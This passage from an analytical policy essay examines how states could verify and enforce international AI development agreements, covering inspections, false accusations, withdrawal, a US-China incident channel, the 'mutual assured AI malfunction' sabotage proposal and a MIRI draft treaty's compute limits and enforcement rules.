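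A request for access needs a particular site and a question that outside evidence can't answer. A host that is complying may still refuse to protect unrelated secrets, and the other side may take the refusal as proof of guilt and prepare for the worst. A compliant host would be less likely to refuse if it were offered a choice, such as a visit or a set of power readings.

Access does not necessarily create trust. SIPRI describes an experiment in which supervisors watched one worker closely and could not easily watch another. Both workers produced the same amount, but most supervisors judged the less closely watched worker more trustworthy, since the other might have been working only because someone was watching.

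**A public accusation** needs at least two independent lines of evidence, preferably ones that the accuser can publish without exposing its sources. A false accusation can make leaders on both sides afraid of looking weak, and the accused may suspect that its rival wants an excuse to break the agreement. A false accusation is also hard to take back. After American officials accused the Soviet Union of being responsible for chemical attacks with "yellow rain", SIPRI observed in 1985 that even conclusive proof that yellow rain had a natural cause would not undo all the political damage.

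**A matching step** means doing what the rival seems to have done, for example by starting a training run above the agreed cap. The government first needs a confirmed breach and a reasonable estimate of its size. If it is wrong about the breach, it becomes the first to break the agreement, and the rival's monitors will correctly report a violation. The rival may then take a matching step of its own. Setting an end date, limiting the size of the step and starting with defensive measures would reduce this danger.

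**Withdrawal** requires strong evidence of a significant violation that continues after complaints, and a judgement that the agreement is no longer worth keeping. If the accusation is wrong, withdrawing can directly start an arms race, because it ends the inspections as well as the limits. Each side is then free to build and less certain about what the other has.

Even a real violation may not justify withdrawal. In early 1990 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had supplied undeclared SS-23 missiles to three allies. It learned this only because East Germany announced that it was destroying its own. The United States concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated the INF Treaty in bad faith, but stayed in the treaty. Hafemeister counts 72 undeclared missiles, against 1,846 that the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations.

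Governments can also keep limits after verification ends. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Russia offered to observe New START's main limits, without verification, for a year after the treaty expired in February 2026. Trump said the idea sounded good but apparently gave no formal answer before the treaty expired. A limit without inspections is weak, but it gives each side a number to compare with its satellite observations.

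### What the incident channel could contribute

The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up could carry private queries, but it might help most by preventing false alarms. If China gave notice of an unusual test or a failed system before American analysts discovered it, the analysts would have less reason to suspect a violation. If such notices halved the false-alarm rate in the example from 10 to 5 per cent, the chance that an alarm reflected a real breach would be 45 per cent, and the remaining alarms would deserve more attention.

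The US-China channel cannot yet be used to judge compliance because it has no detailed treaty text to apply. Heritage Foundation's *New START* notes that both START and New START had a commission for raising compliance concerns. Those commissions had a detailed treaty to work from. A named contact and a deadline for answers would help the channel, though a cheat could still use the exchange to gain time.

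### Threatening sabotage instead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes another form of restraint. If a state tried to gain a dominant lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking it first and attacking its data centres if that failed. Since every state would expect this, none would try. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

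Threatening sabotage requires no inspectors or treaty, but the saboteur has to know where the rival's project is, how advanced it is, and whether it is a bid for dominance or an ordinary commercial model. This may be harder than judging compliance, because no agreed text defines what is forbidden. A government that attacked because of the single alarm in the example would usually hit a state that had done nothing wrong.

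Sabotage may also leave the target's most important AI capabilities intact, because the target can keep copies of its weights elsewhere and rent chips to replace those it loses. Sabotage poses little threat to an army that runs a published model on a few servers.

Supporters of the idea can reply that a serious bid for dominance would need a huge data centre and many staff, which are hard to hide. Deterrence also doesn't require certainty, since a state may hold back if it sees a fair chance of losing its investment. Rivals would probably consider sabotage anyway, and discussing the limits in advance might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. These replies are reasonable for the largest projects but much weaker for small or secret ones.

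The threat must also be believable. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Israel and the United States still bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, which suggests that the sabotage had only delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Neither attack risked nuclear retaliation from Iran, but an attack on an American or Chinese data centre would carry that risk.

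In February 2026, Patell and Guest reported wide disagreement over how likely a preventive attack would be, and they placed Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. Doubts about American capabilities and plans make reassurance easier, but they also make a threat of sabotage less believable, because a government that isn't sure of the danger has less reason to risk nuclear war to stop it. Instead of attacking, a frightened rival might develop AI more recklessly to keep up.

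A state that expected sabotage could also easily mistake an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, or an ordinary fault that ruined a training run, for the start of an attack.

### How a draft agreement would enforce its rules

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines inspections with a right to sabotage. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and forbid groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent utilisation, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The limits are strict because the draft treats a single superintelligence anywhere as a possible cause of human extinction. That premise rules out accepting the small undetected violations that Nitze's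 standard allows.

Many of the procedures come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, with some important changes.

| | Draft AI agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a query | Acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within 5 days | Reply within 10 days |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Needs consensus in the executive council | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it |
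| Responding to a violation | Extra monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions or "protective actions" | Sanctions and referral to the United Nations |
| Withdrawing | 12 months' notice and surrender of large groups of chips | 90 days' notice |

The executive council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. "Protective actions", which include hacking, seizing chips and military strikes, would not need the council's approval in advance. One state could act alone if it had "credible evidence", and the council would review the action. Although the draft calls for sanctions and other peaceful measures first, except in emergencies, a government that suspected a violation could still find it easier under these rules to attack a data centre than to inspect it.

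The draft does not specify how strong "credible evidence" has to be, so the first alarm in the example could qualify even though it is more likely to be false than true. The agreement would be safer with the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule for inspections and a requirement for independent confirmation before any attack. The draft also has countries promise not to treat a measured protective action as a provocation, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after an air strike on its territory.

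Once the council approved an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, who could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Those searches might stop the host from removing chips, but it could still send out a two-terabyte file of weights in about four and a half hours over an ordinary one-gigabit connection.

The withdrawal terms would also be hard to enforce. A state that withdraws in order to race has a strong reason to keep its chips. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to build nuclear weapons, and the UN sanctions that followed did not stop it.
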